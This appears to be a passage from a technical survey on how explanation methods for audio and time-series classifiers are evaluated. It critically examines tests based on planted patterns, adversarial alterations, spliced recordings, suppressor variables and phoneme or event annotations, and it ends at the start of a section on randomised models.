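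The area under the precision-recall curve also depends only on the ranking. The tester marks all steps whose score reaches some threshold, then lowers the threshold until every step is marked. Precision is the share of marked steps that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window that is marked. In the example, the first three marks give a precision of 1, 1/2 and 2/3 and a recall of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is 1 if every step in the window ranks above every step outside it. A random ranking gets about p, the window's share of the series. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore rescale the area A to (A − p)/(1 − p), which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

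### Recordings spliced from several speakers

For natural speech, a tester can get a known answer by joining recordings of different people. Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognise 5,994 speakers. They compared Layer-CAM with Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ computes each channel's weight from the positive gradients only. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It multiplies the spectrogram by each channel in turn, runs the network on the result, and uses the target speaker's probability as that channel's weight.

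Li and colleagues first ran deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 recordings of one speaker each, with the silences cut out. The three methods scored about the same, with Layer-CAM slightly ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that all three find regions that matter, because the maps beat two reference orders, one random and one running from left to right. But in each test they base this conclusion on the reference order that was easier to beat. They use random order for insertion, where restoring whole time steps from left to right raised accuracy quickly, and left-to-right order for deletion, where random gaps lowered accuracy quickly. These recordings therefore gave them little reason to prefer one method, and only moderate evidence that any of them worked.

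Layer-CAM clearly outperformed the other two methods on the spliced recordings. Let A be the speaker that the map should explain, and B another speaker. In a recording of the form B-A-B, evidence for A should lie in the middle part. In the example that Li and colleagues show, Layer-CAM marked A's part and left out almost all of B's, while the other two methods marked both speakers. Layer-CAM also did much better in deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 recordings of this form.

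They then used the maps as masks, multiplying the spectrogram by the map so that unmarked regions faded out. They took the maps from each of the network's four blocks of layers, and also averaged the maps over blocks. For each, they recorded how often the network named A. The table gives this as a percentage of recordings.

| Map used as a mask | A-B | A-B-A | B-A-B | A-B-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
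| None | 49.15 | 83.55 | 15.35 | 30.30 |
| Grad-CAM++, all blocks | 47.70 | 81.50 | 16.10 | 27.95 |
| Score-CAM, all blocks | 47.50 | 80.65 | 16.10 | 27.45 |
| Layer-CAM, all blocks | 71.55 | 92.20 | 44.60 | 58.90 |
| Layer-CAM, second block | 61.85 | 85.00 | 35.20 | 45.15 |
| Layer-CAM, first block | 6.75 | 8.90 | 4.15 | 3.90 |

With all blocks combined, Layer-CAM nearly tripled the network's accuracy on B-A-B, while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM changed it by less than one point, probably because they, like Grad-CAM, give each channel a single weight. If a channel responds to any voice, that weight brings in B's speech along with A's, whereas Layer-CAM can keep the channel's response to A and drop its response to B. This weakness could not show up in recordings of a single speaker because they had no other voice to mark by mistake.

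Li and colleagues write that Layer-CAM improves recognition with the maps from all layers, but their own figures contradict this. The map from the first block alone cut accuracy on A-B from 49.15 to 6.75 percent. On A-B-A, the maps from the third and fourth blocks also did slightly worse than no mask. Yet adding the first block's map to the other three raised accuracy on A-B from 59.85 to 71.55 percent. Perhaps this map, which has the full resolution of the spectrogram, marks scattered cells. It would then leave too little speech to recognise on its own, but could sharpen the coarser maps when averaged with them. Whether Layer-CAM improves recognition therefore depends on which layers are used, and a mask from the wrong layer can be worse than no mask.

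The gain in accuracy is also only indirect evidence that the maps locate A's speech. The maps must have been computed for A, since the unaided network usually failed to name A in B-A-B. Because Layer-CAM's weights depend on what would raise A's score, a mask made from its map might push the network towards naming A even where the marked cells contain nothing of A's voice. One could test for this by making the map for a speaker who is absent from the recording and measuring how often the network then names that person. Li and colleagues do not report such a control, or the share of relevance that fell within A's part. Even a perfect result would show only that a method can find the right few seconds. The right answer within A's speech is unknown, so a map that marked all of it evenly would pass.

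### Altered recordings that change a classifier's answer

Another way to get a known answer is to change an ordinary recording slightly. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but which makes a model change its answer. The alteration must have caused the new answer, so one might expect a good explanation to mark it.

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested LIME in this way on a network that detects singing in music. The network takes a spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds of audio, which they divided into 20 rectangles (four frequency bands by five time segments). LIME then scored each rectangle using 8,192 altered copies of the spectrogram.

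Praher and colleagues first drew conspicuous shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network classified them as "singing", and LIME marked the shapes. They remark that they could have stopped there and trusted the method. They then tested alterations that people would hardly notice. These could be spread over the whole spectrogram, so the researchers kept only the parts of each alteration that lay in LIME's three top-ranked rectangles. If LIME had found the cause, these parts should have been enough to change the classification. They changed it from "no singing" to "singing" in 41 to 53 percent of cases, and the other way in 21 to 32 percent, depending on whether the researchers had altered the waveform or the spectrogram.

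Three rectangles may be too few, so they also tried every number up to 20. For comparison, they kept the rectangles where the alteration was strongest. Choosing by strength did better than LIME at almost every number. When they kept all the rectangles that LIME weighted positively, the answer for altered waveforms changed from "singing" to "no singing" 49 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the same number of rectangles chosen by strength. The comparison is harsh because it uses knowledge of the alteration that no explanation method has. Still, it shows that a small set of rectangles was often enough to change the answer and that LIME did not select it.

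The clearest test used only recordings in which altering a single rectangle was enough. LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of them. Random choice would succeed in one of 20, so LIME may still have found something. LIME's own measure of quality is fidelity, the R² of the linear model it fits, which measures how well that model reproduces the network's outputs on the altered copies. Fidelity was only slightly higher on average when LIME picked the right rectangle, and the ranges for right and wrong picks overlapped heavily, so it was little help in spotting wrong picks.

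It is not so clear that altering one rectangle lets Praher and colleagues know exactly what the correct explanation is, although they assume it does.

The alteration explains why the answer changed, whereas LIME is meant to explain why the output is as high as it is. Suppose the network answers "singing" when its output exceeds 0.51, and one rectangle contributes 0.40 and another 0.05, for a total of 0.45. An alteration that raises the second contribution to 0.13 brings the total to 0.53 and changes the answer. A correct explanation of the 0.53 would still rank the first rectangle above the altered one, but the test would count this as a mistake. The results do not show how often this happened. A fairer test would check whether the alteration raised LIME's weight for the altered rectangle more than for any other.

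The idea came from work on images. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) altered a confined region of each photograph and checked whether explanations recovered it. LIME did best of the methods they tried. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, 2022) point out that a compact alteration favours methods that mark compact regions, as LIME does. They repeated the singing experiment and also tested gradient methods on five image networks, using alterations that could cover the whole picture. They conclude that the methods often missed the regions that mattered most, in both audio and images.

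### Planted patterns in time series

Ismail and others published an influential set of artificial time series in 2020. They argued that general-purpose attribution methods confuse when something matters with which sensor it matters in, and proposed a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) follows their design to build 120 datasets, half with one sensor and half with several. The backgrounds range from plain noise to regular oscillations. To mark the class, the researchers added a constant within a chosen region for one class and subtracted it for the other. The region ranges from less than 5 percent of the time steps to a box covering more than 30 percent of the data.

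Höllig and colleagues tested nine attribution methods and two that explain by example, using only networks with an accuracy above 90 percent. No method was clearly best, and none consistently beat plain gradients and occlusion. Temporal saliency rescaling raised the relevance mass accuracy of some methods and lowered that of others. Relevance mass accuracy was lower on average than relevance rank accuracy, so the methods tended to rank the planted steps highly but spread much of their relevance elsewhere. All methods found the planted region less well when there were several sensors. In the paper, "reliability" means how well a method locates this region.

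Baer and colleagues used simpler data to test whether location scores agree with deletion scores. Each series had 150 steps of random noise plus one planted pattern, which could be a raised level, a bump, a wave or a slope. Both classes contained the same pattern, but in four datasets it was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it lasted twice as long, 60 steps instead of 30. They trained two networks on each dataset and explained the networks' answers with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

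For location they used the rescaled area under the precision-recall curve. For deletion they removed time steps in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and averaged the difference in the network's probability for the class:

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (P_least,i − P_most,i)

Here i is the number of steps removed so far. A good map gives a positive value, because removing the most relevant steps first should lower the probability sooner.

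The two scores largely contradicted each other. The maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when scored by location, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when scored by deletion. Within a dataset and class, the rank correlation between the scores of individual series lay between −0.18 and 0.29, so a researcher could infer almost nothing about one score from the other. The differences between classes could be large. On one network, integrated gradients scored 0.256 for the low waves and 0.645 for the high ones, a gap that an average over both classes would have hidden.

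The contradiction may come partly from the data. When one class has a long wave and the other a short one, a network can recognise the short wave only by noticing that it stops early. The evidence for class 0 then lies partly in the quiet steps just outside the window. A faithful map could mark those steps and lose points for location, which would help explain why class 0 did worse on that score. Baer and colleagues concede a similar point about raised levels. The methods seemed to mark the points where the level changed instead of the whole stretch, and those points may well be all that the networks needed.

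### An input that only cancels noise

The two kinds of test can disagree even when the explanation is perfect. Consider a model with three inputs:

x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n,  x₃ = unrelated noise

The signal s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, equally often. The noise n has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, follows a bell curve, and is independent of s. Only x₁ contains any information about the class on its own. But the model can use x₂ to clean up x₁. If it subtracts w times x₂, it gets

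x₁ − w·x₂ = s + (1 − w)·n

Setting w = 1 removes the remaining noise, so the best model is f = x₁ − x₂ = s, which does not use x₃ and is always right. Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, like the 12 uninformative numbers in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data.

Replacing x₂ with zero changes the output to s + n, which has the right sign only when the noise does not outweigh the signal. With these numbers, accuracy falls from 100 to 63 percent. Replacing x₃ changes nothing. In a deletion test, a map that ranks x₂ above x₃ therefore does better than one with the reverse ranking. In a location test, relevance on either x₂ or x₃ counts as an error, because the planted signal is in x₁ alone.

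If s = 1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3, which add up to the output of 1. If the tester uses the absolute values of the scores, relevance mass accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57. A map that put everything on x₁ would get a perfect 1, although it leaves out half of what the model computes. If the tester counts only positive scores, integrated gradients also gets a perfect 1, so the result depends on a convention that readers may not notice.

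The deletion test is the better test of faithfulness here, because the model does use x₂. The location test is about where in the data the information about the class lies. A doctor looking for signs of a disease may care more about that, but knowing it would not tell her how the network works.

Networks that process sound have many chances to use suppressors. A network that recognises words in a moving car could estimate the engine's hum from the pauses and discount it during the words. Its answer would then depend on the pauses, even though they contain no information about which word was spoken. The same can happen with artificial data. Where the background is a regular oscillation, as in some of Höllig and colleagues' datasets, a network can predict the background inside the planted region from the steps around it, so some of the relevance that their scores count as misplaced may be faithful.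 Independent noise, as in Baer and colleagues' data, avoids this because a network cannot predict the noise inside the window from the noise outside it.

### Whether the model uses what the researchers planted

An accurate network may have found a shortcut, meaning an unintended difference between the classes. Baer warns that generating the data can introduce such differences, for example in the overall statistics of the series.

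Rescaling can easily introduce an unintended clue to the class outside the planted feature. Baer and colleagues standardised their series before training, apparently each one separately, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In some of their datasets, the level rises by 1 in class 0 and by 2 in class 1, for 60 of the 150 steps, with noise of standard deviation 1. The larger rise gives the series a higher mean and a wider spread, so standardising pushes the other 90 steps further down and shrinks their noise more. By calculation, those steps average −0.36 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, and the standard deviation of their noise falls to 0.90 and 0.71. A network could then tell the classes apart partly from these steps, although a location test counts any relevance there as an error. The same would happen with speech if a program evened out the loudness of each recording, since a loud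 planted word would make everything around it quieter.

A network may use only some of the features that researchers plant in its training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. The network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that correctly left out the centre would have lost points if it had been scored against all the planted objects. Checking accuracy, the usual safeguard, therefore does not show which features the network relies on.

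To solve this, they build the network as well as the data. They set the weights by hand so that the network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. Every pixel of those colours counts equally, so the correct map is known exactly. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative scores, even when the pixels were close together and had similar colours. A single failure like this refutes the claim that a method works on every network of a given type. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method works on trained networks, because they may compute in ways that nobody would design by hand.

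Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep a trained network but take the right answer from its behaviour. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds with separate parts such as wings, tail and beak. To get a time series, they follow the bird's outline and record its distance from a fixed central point. They then remove a part from the picture, trace the outline again, and measure how much the network's output changes. The change is the true importance gₖ of part k:

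gₖ = f(x) − f(x without part k)

The training data for the original pictures includes birds with missing parts, so that such inputs are familiar to the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also argue that the network need not be accurate, since the question is what it uses to reach its answers. This reasoning is sound, and it matters here because their time-series classifier was poor, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63.

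However, the definition of importance strongly affects which method scores best. The definition used here is the same as occlusion's, so it also gives redundant cues an importance of zero. RISE, which is closely related to occlusion, scored highest on the time series. Its overlap with the true importance was 0.522, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.442 for LIME. The effect is clearer in an experiment with a table of three numbers, where the researchers lowered one number by a hundredth of its range and took the change in output as its importance. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the plain gradient scored 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients.

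The rankings also changed from one kind of data to another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a second score that measures how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant places, where 0.5 is chance. On silhouettes of the birds, KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from samples, scored 0.848 and RISE 0.573. On time series made from the outlines of such birds, KernelSHAP fell to 0.500 and RISE came first with 0.709. The type of data may not be the only cause, because the networks differed and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of the silhouettes but single steps of the series. Still, if a ranking changes between silhouettes and outlines, there is little reason to expect it to hold for natural speech, where the cues overlap, repeat and spread over the whole recording.

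## Comparison with expert annotations and time alignments

Researchers rarely know what evidence a model used in a natural recording, but they often know when a sound, word or event occurs, because someone has marked the times by hand or a program has worked them out from a transcript. If a network detects the word "little", a researcher can check whether an attribution method highlights the moment when the speaker says it. The annotated stretch serves as a proxy ground truth, used in place of the unknown true explanation.

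This comparison assumes that the model uses the whole annotated event and nothing else. A good model can violate any part of this assumption. It might recognise a bark from its first tenth of a second, or a dog partly from the voice of the owner calling it. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) consider it reasonable to assume for their tasks that the model uses nothing outside the event, but think it unlikely that every part of the event matters.

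### How precise the annotations are

Phonemes have the most fine-grained annotations. In TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 people reading English sentences, linguists marked where each phoneme begins and ends. These boundaries are partly conventional, because speakers move gradually from one sound to the next. *Gradient boundaries through confidence intervals for forced alignment estimates using model ensembles* (2025) notes that developers of alignment programs treat hand-placed boundaries as correct for practical reasons, without necessarily believing they are.

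For larger collections, researchers use forced alignment, which needs only the recording, a transcript and usually a pronunciation dictionary. People often pronounce words like "for" differently from their dictionary forms, and *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) warns that ignoring this variation affects the boundaries. *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation* (2026) reports that studies commonly count how many automatic boundaries fall within 10 to 50 milliseconds of the manual ones, though some accept errors of up to 200 milliseconds. An error of 50 milliseconds could misplace most of a short phoneme, although it matters little for a long word.

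For other sounds, people listen and mark what they hear. In *RealDESED* (2026), a collection of household recordings, 645 annotators marked 15 kinds of event using a waveform and a spectrogram as aids. They marked repeated sounds of one kind separately only if they heard a distinct pause between them. Three quick barks can therefore be marked as one event, even though the short gaps between them contain no bark for a model to use.

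### Phonemes in a single sentence

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used TIMIT's phoneme boundaries to test LIME. They chose a phoneme recogniser instead of a full speech recogniser because they expected only nearby sounds to influence each phoneme. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification* (2025), describes the same experiment in more detail.

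The recogniser transcribed the same sentence read by all 630 speakers. To explain one phoneme in the output, the researchers applied LIME to segments of the recording, silencing some of them in each altered copy and noting whether the recogniser still produced that phoneme. They ranked the segments by LIME's weights and compared three versions:

- LIME uses the hand-marked phonemes as segments and can silence any of them.
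- LIME-WS uses the same segments but silences only those within a limited window.
- LIME-TS also uses a window, but cuts the recording into equal segments of 70 milliseconds, so it needs no hand-marked boundaries.

Their validity score is

Vₖ = Nₖ/N

where N is the number of phonemes explained and Nₖ is the number for which the true segment is among the k highest-ranked. The table gives the scores in percent, each followed by the score of a random ranking.

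| Method | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40 (random: 0) | 62 (random: 6) | 67 (random: 13) |
| LIME-WS | 49 (random: 3) | 76 (random: 9) | 83 (random: 15) |
| LIME-TS | 86 (random: 3) | 96 (random: 12) | 97 (random: 16) |

Even plain LIME scores far above the random ranking, so its output evidently reflects something about where the recogniser gets its information. However, the 630 recordings contain the same few dozen phonemes in the same order, so the scores could differ on other sentences.

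Wu and colleagues conclude that LIME-TS is the most reliable of the three, but their scoring is more lenient towards it. Each hand-marked segment matches exactly one phoneme, whereas a phoneme can span two or more of LIME-TS's time segments, any of which counts as correct. For example, a phoneme lasting from 130 to 220 milliseconds fills the time segment from 140 to 210 and extends 10 milliseconds into the segment on either side. If LIME-TS ranks the segment from 210 to 280 first, it apparently gets full credit, although six-sevenths of that segment belongs to the next sound.

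The 2023 paper says that about 40 percent of phonemes span several time segments, while Wu's thesis says that they always do, and usually span two. The thesis figure fits the lengths better, since a hand-marked segment of average length, 78 milliseconds, would touch 2.1 time segments on average. The thesis acknowledges that the scoring makes LIME-TS look better. The size of this advantage can be roughly estimated by giving LIME-WS two guesses instead of one. It would then score between 49 and 76 percent, so the lenient scoring could explain much of the gap between 49 and 86 percent, but probably not all of it.

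### What the window gives away

The window may also make the true segment easier to find. Wu and colleagues do not report its length, and they describe its position in two ways. In their introduction, it lies around the phoneme of interest. If so, the segments outside it are never silenced, so LIME has no data on their effect, and only the true segment's neighbours can outrank it. A fair random ranking would then shuffle only the segments in the window, but they shuffled all the segments in the sentence.

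If the window holds w segments and c of them count as correct, a random ranking places at least one correct segment in the top k with probability

1 − C(w − c, k)/C(w, k)

where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments out of w. With a window of seven segments and one correct answer, as for LIME-WS, this gives 14 percent for first place, 43 percent for the top three and 71 percent for the top five. With two correct answers, as is usual for LIME-TS, it gives 29, 71 and 95 percent. By this standard, the 86 percent that LIME-TS achieved for first place would still be good evidence, but its 97 percent for the top five would be barely better than chance. A rule that always chose the middle of the window would do better than any of the three methods without running the recogniser at all.

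However, the paper describes a window that slides along the recording one segment at a time. The window therefore covers every segment and does not reveal where the phoneme is, so shuffling the whole sentence is a fair comparison. The improvement over plain LIME would then come from silencing only a few neighbouring segments at once. Readers cannot tell how much of the improvement is real without the window's length and the results for a random ranking within it.

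A method can also get a high validity score by guessing where the phoneme is, without explaining the recogniser. The fifth phoneme in the output usually corresponds to the fifth hand-marked segment, so counting would score well until the recogniser added or dropped a phoneme. The recogniser uses sound outside the phoneme's own segment too. In an illustration in Wu's thesis, silencing an "s" changes the recogniser's answer for the neighbouring "d" to "dh", the sound at the start of "this". The validity score would count a faithful explanation as wrong if it ranked the neighbour first.

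The researchers also used LIME-WS to study a common mistake, in which the recogniser transcribed the vowel "er" as "uw". The mistake occurred mainly at two positions in the sentence. For women, the segments that most often ranked highest were just after the first position. The sounds that followed may well have caused the mistake, but the annotations cannot confirm this because they show only where the phoneme is. For men, two of the top three segments were near the second position. The thesis suggests that such differences could guide improvements for each gender. But 64 percent of these mistakes for women occurred at the first position, compared with 47 percent for men, so the explanations may largely reflect where the mistakes occurred, which the researchers could find without LIME by counting the mistakes at each position.

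### Words, barks and drum hits

Bolaños and colleagues compared explanation methods on a wider range of sounds. They used three kinds of task:

- A network detects the word "little" in recordings of audiobooks, with 82 percent accuracy. Forced alignment supplies the word's location.
- A network trained on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, detects speech, music or dogs. Human annotators marked the events.
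- A network counts the kicks, or bass drum hits, in artificial sequences of ten drum hits, with 97 percent accuracy. The researchers placed the kicks, so they know exactly where they are.

They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 copies, masking between 20 and 40 percent of each copy. They masked blocks of one, three or five segments with either zeros or noise. As in LIME, they then scored the segments by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs.

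The researchers tried three surrogates. The first, linear regression, gives a variant of LIME. The second, SHAP, is also linear, but weights each copy of the recording by how many segments are masked. SHAP usually also forces the surrogate to match the network's output for a fully masked recording. The researchers dropped this constraint because it worsened the results, so their scores are no longer strict estimates of Shapley values. The third, a random forest, combines many decision trees and can represent interactions between segments, such as two cues that can each replace the other, but its importance scores do not show whether a segment raised or lowered the output.

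To score an explanation, they labelled a segment as part of the event if more than 90 milliseconds of it overlapped the annotation, and as outside if there was no overlap. They ignored the segments in between, which makes the score less sensitive to small errors in the boundaries. They then computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen segment from the event has a higher importance than a randomly chosen segment from outside:

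AUC = (number of pairs in the right order)/(number of pairs)

Suppose the two segments inside an event have importances of 0.6 and 0.2, and the three outside have 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The inside segment has the higher importance in five of the six inside-outside pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

They scored only recordings that contained the event and that the network classified correctly. For AudioSet they also dropped the half with the lowest scores for the event. This left 50 recordings for the drums, 50 for "little", 52 for music, 71 for speech and 44 for dogs. All methods scored well above 0.5, and almost 1 for "little". A random forest was best on every task. Masking with noise worked better for the drums, and masking with zeros worked better for the AudioSet sounds.

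The result for "little" is the most convincing. A method that only marked loud segments would probably do well on barks, which tend to stand out, but it could not find one word among many. Bolaños and colleagues compare their methods with chance and not with a method based on loudness, so the AudioSet scores are harder to interpret.

They also infer from the result for "little" that the network needs the full word, and suggest that such explanations could replace forced alignment. The evidence for both claims is weaker. If the word lasts 300 milliseconds, usually only two segments count as inside it, and the score ignores the edges. The result therefore shows that the middle of the word matters, but not that the beginning and end do. It also doesn't test whether the method finds the word's boundaries, which is what alignment is for.

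An average AUC near 1 also does not mean that the top-ranked segment is usually right. A ten-second recording has 100 segments. If the event covers ten of them, and the method ranks one outside segment first but orders all the others correctly, 890 of the 900 pairs of event and outside segments are in the right order and the AUC is 0.99. The same explanation would count as a failure under Wu and colleagues' score for first place.

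### When deletion and annotations disagree

Bolaños and colleagues also computed a deletion score, which they call faithfulness, by masking the most important 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of segments and measuring how far the network's output fell. For the drums, SHAP scored best on deletion but worst against the annotations. The researchers trust the annotations more, partly because a method can improve its deletion score by marking suppressor variables. However, marking these variables is correct if the model uses them.

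The counting task may explain some of the disagreement. If a sequence contains three kicks and the tester masks one, the network should count two, and its score for "three" should drop sharply. A method can therefore score well on deletion by finding one kick, but it must find all three to match the annotations. The best method on deletion also depended on how much the tester removed. When the tester removed 20 percent, a random forest with noise came first, as it did on the annotations.

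The drum annotations could give a faithful explanation a low score. Because every sequence has ten hits, a network could work out the number of kicks by counting the snares, toms and cymbals and subtracting the total from ten. Its evidence would then lie entirely outside the annotated kicks. The best explanations did find the kicks, so the network apparently did not rely mainly on this strategy, but the annotations alone could not have ruled it out.

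### Annotations that are too long

A drum hit is loudest at the start and fades quickly, so the end of each annotated kick is nearly silent. A method that correctly ignores this part loses points. Bolaños and colleagues measured the effect by computing the AUC with progressively more of the end of each kick left out. When they kept only the first quarter of a second, their best method scored almost 1. The ranking of the six surrogate and mask combinations never changed, so they argue that annotations can still be used to rank methods if they contain the important part.

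This need not hold in general. Suppose an annotation covers five segments but the network uses only the first. A precise method gives that segment an importance of 1 and every other segment 0. The other four annotated segments tie with everything outside the annotation, so the AUC is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6. A cruder method that marks all five segments equally gets 1. When the tester keeps only the first segment, both methods get 1. With the full annotation, the cruder method scores higher only because it marks segments that the network ignores. The researchers say that other models and datasets need testing. They also tested only annotations that include too much, and shortening an annotation cannot show whether the model used something outside it.

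### Coughs in happy speech

A mismatch with the annotations can also reveal something about the model. To test whether explanations could expose an unwanted shortcut, Bolaños and colleagues trained a network to classify speech as happy, angry, sad or neutral. They then trained a second network on the same recordings, but added one of 40 different coughs at a random moment to each "happy" recording.

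With the coughs, the network's AUC for separating happy recordings from the rest rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which shows that the second network used the coughs. The explanations, from a random forest with zeros as the mask, located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A perfect score for locating the coughs may not be the right target, because the network could still use the speech.

The researchers also explained both networks' answers for the same recording, which contained a cough. The cough was the most important part for the second network. For the first, the explanation gave most weight to the word "great" and some to "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". Their web page *uncover cleverhans* has more examples with a similar contrast. This contrast is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with an annotation, because a method that simply marked conspicuous sounds would have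 marked the cough for both networks. The first network's explanation also gave the cough some importance, perhaps because coughs were rare in its training data. The researchers report an average AUC for locating the coughs only for the second network. The same figure for the first would have shown how large the difference usually is.

It is uncertain whether the explanations would expose such a problem if nobody knew about it beforehand, though Bolaños and colleagues conclude that they would. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user does not know what the shortcut is, and they doubt that explanations help to detect it (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). A cough is easy to hear once an explanation points to it. But if all the happy recordings came from a different microphone, the difference would run through each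 whole recording, and no explanation in terms of time could locate it. Bolaños and colleagues themselves cite research on shortcuts in speech recordings used to detect Alzheimer's disease, including work on differences in recording conditions.

### What a mismatch can mean

In the cough experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut the network had learned, but usually they do not. Suppose a network labels a recording "dog", an annotator has marked a bark at three seconds, and the explanation marks a man calling "here, boy" at six seconds. The method may have failed, or the network may have learned that people who call like this often have dogs with them. The annotator may also have missed a faint bark at six seconds. In one of the AudioSet recordings, the explanation marked a bark that was missing from the annotations.

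The tester can mask the bark and the call in turn. If the score for "dog" stays high without the bark but drops sharply without the call, the network probably relied on the call. This is a small deletion test, so the result depends on the choice of mask, and redundant cues can hide each other's effects. Still, it provides information about the network that the annotation lacks.

Bolaños and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by scoring only correct answers, because a network that gives a wrong answer may have used something outside the event. But a correct answer can also come from a shortcut, as with the coughs. Leaving out mistakes also prevents the test from measuring how well a method explains them, although developers often want explanations of mistakes.

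Wu and colleagues found that LIME ranked the true segment first for 42 percent of phonemes spoken by men and 35 percent of those spoken by women. Men make up 70 percent of the speakers in TIMIT, and the researchers attribute the difference to the recogniser's greater familiarity with male voices. LIME may have explained the recogniser less well for women, or the recogniser may have relied more on neighbouring sounds for less familiar voices, in which case LIME would be right to rank the true segment first less often.

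Agreement with an annotation is not conclusive either. If the network relied on the man's call and the method marked the loudest sound, the method could get a perfect score by marking the bark. The comparison directly measures plausibility. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the annotated event and a simple rule, such as marking loud segments, could not have found it.

### Words that the sound does not supply

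The assumption fails more often for full speech recognisers than for classifiers of single sounds, because recognisers also use context. When a passing car drowns out the last word of "she poured herself a cup of", a recogniser may still output "tea". Its evidence lies in the earlier words and in what it learned in training about which words go together. An explanation that marks "cup" would be right, but a score based on the time span of "tea" would count it as wrong.

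In French, *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so a recogniser must infer the spelling from another word, such as *le* or *les* before it. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings that contain both a homophone and the word that determines its spelling, and used forced alignment to locate the two words. All five recognisers in the study transcribed both words correctly in every recording.

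The researchers then silenced the cue word, such as *les*, and measured how much the recogniser's confidence in the spelling of the second word fell. Two of the recognisers convert sound directly into text, and their confidence fell significantly. The other three were versions of Whisper, which generates text one piece at a time, based on both the sound and the text so far. Silencing the cue hardly affected them. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when the researchers left the sound intact but replaced the cue in the text already generated with an unknown token.

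An explanation that scores only the sound cannot show this reliance on text. The sound of *les* may still matter to Whisper's transcript, however. In the experiment, the researchers silenced the spoken *les* but still gave Whisper the correct written one. In ordinary use, Whisper would have to write that word itself, and without the sound it might write something else, which could change the spelling of *livres*.

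The correct explanation also depends on the question. The sound of *livres* explains why the recogniser wrote a form of "book" rather than "table", while the sound or text of *les* explains why it wrote the plural. An alignment gives one time span for the word, so it cannot separate the two questions.

Recognisers can even output words where the sound has been removed. *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that masks private words before sending a recording to a recogniser in the cloud. The recogniser can return plausible words for the masked stretches, which the system then has to remove. Something similar may happen with incomplete words. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) examined how a version of Whisper handles slips of the tongue, and suggests that when a speaker breaks off a wrong word,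 the recogniser may rely more on the surrounding words to identify the intended one.

Time alignments are also harder to use for checking methods that score positions inside the network instead of the recording itself. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) points out that a recogniser can in principle make few mistakes without keeping an accurate internal record of when each word occurred. The network may have moved the information about a word to a position that does not match the word's time span in the recording.

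Wu says one reason for testing LIME on phonemes first is that surrounding words have an influence. For three full recognisers, the thesis instead measures how much of a recording an explanation includes and how far explanations agree across recognisers. Neither measure shows that an explanation is correct. When the transcript had to stay exactly the same, the explanations for Google's recogniser included an average of 86 to 93 percent of the sound in 20 recordings, depending on the method. Explanations that large would overlap with most annotated words even if the method had chosen the sound at random.

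Before using alignments to score explanations of a full recogniser, a tester can silence each word in turn and check whether the recogniser still outputs it. If it does, the context was enough to predict the word, and the word's time span is a poor proxy for the evidence the recogniser used.

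## Stability across retrained and randomised models

Annotations and word timings describe the recording, so agreement with them cannot show that an explanation depends on the network. To test for this dependence, a tester can keep the recording and change the network. If she replaces the learned weights with random ones, the network no longer does its job, and the explanation should change. If she retrains the network in the same way and it answers as before, one might expect the explanation to stay the same. She can run both tests without understanding the recording, but she has to assume how much the network itself has changed, and that assumption is hard to check.

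### Replacing the learned weights

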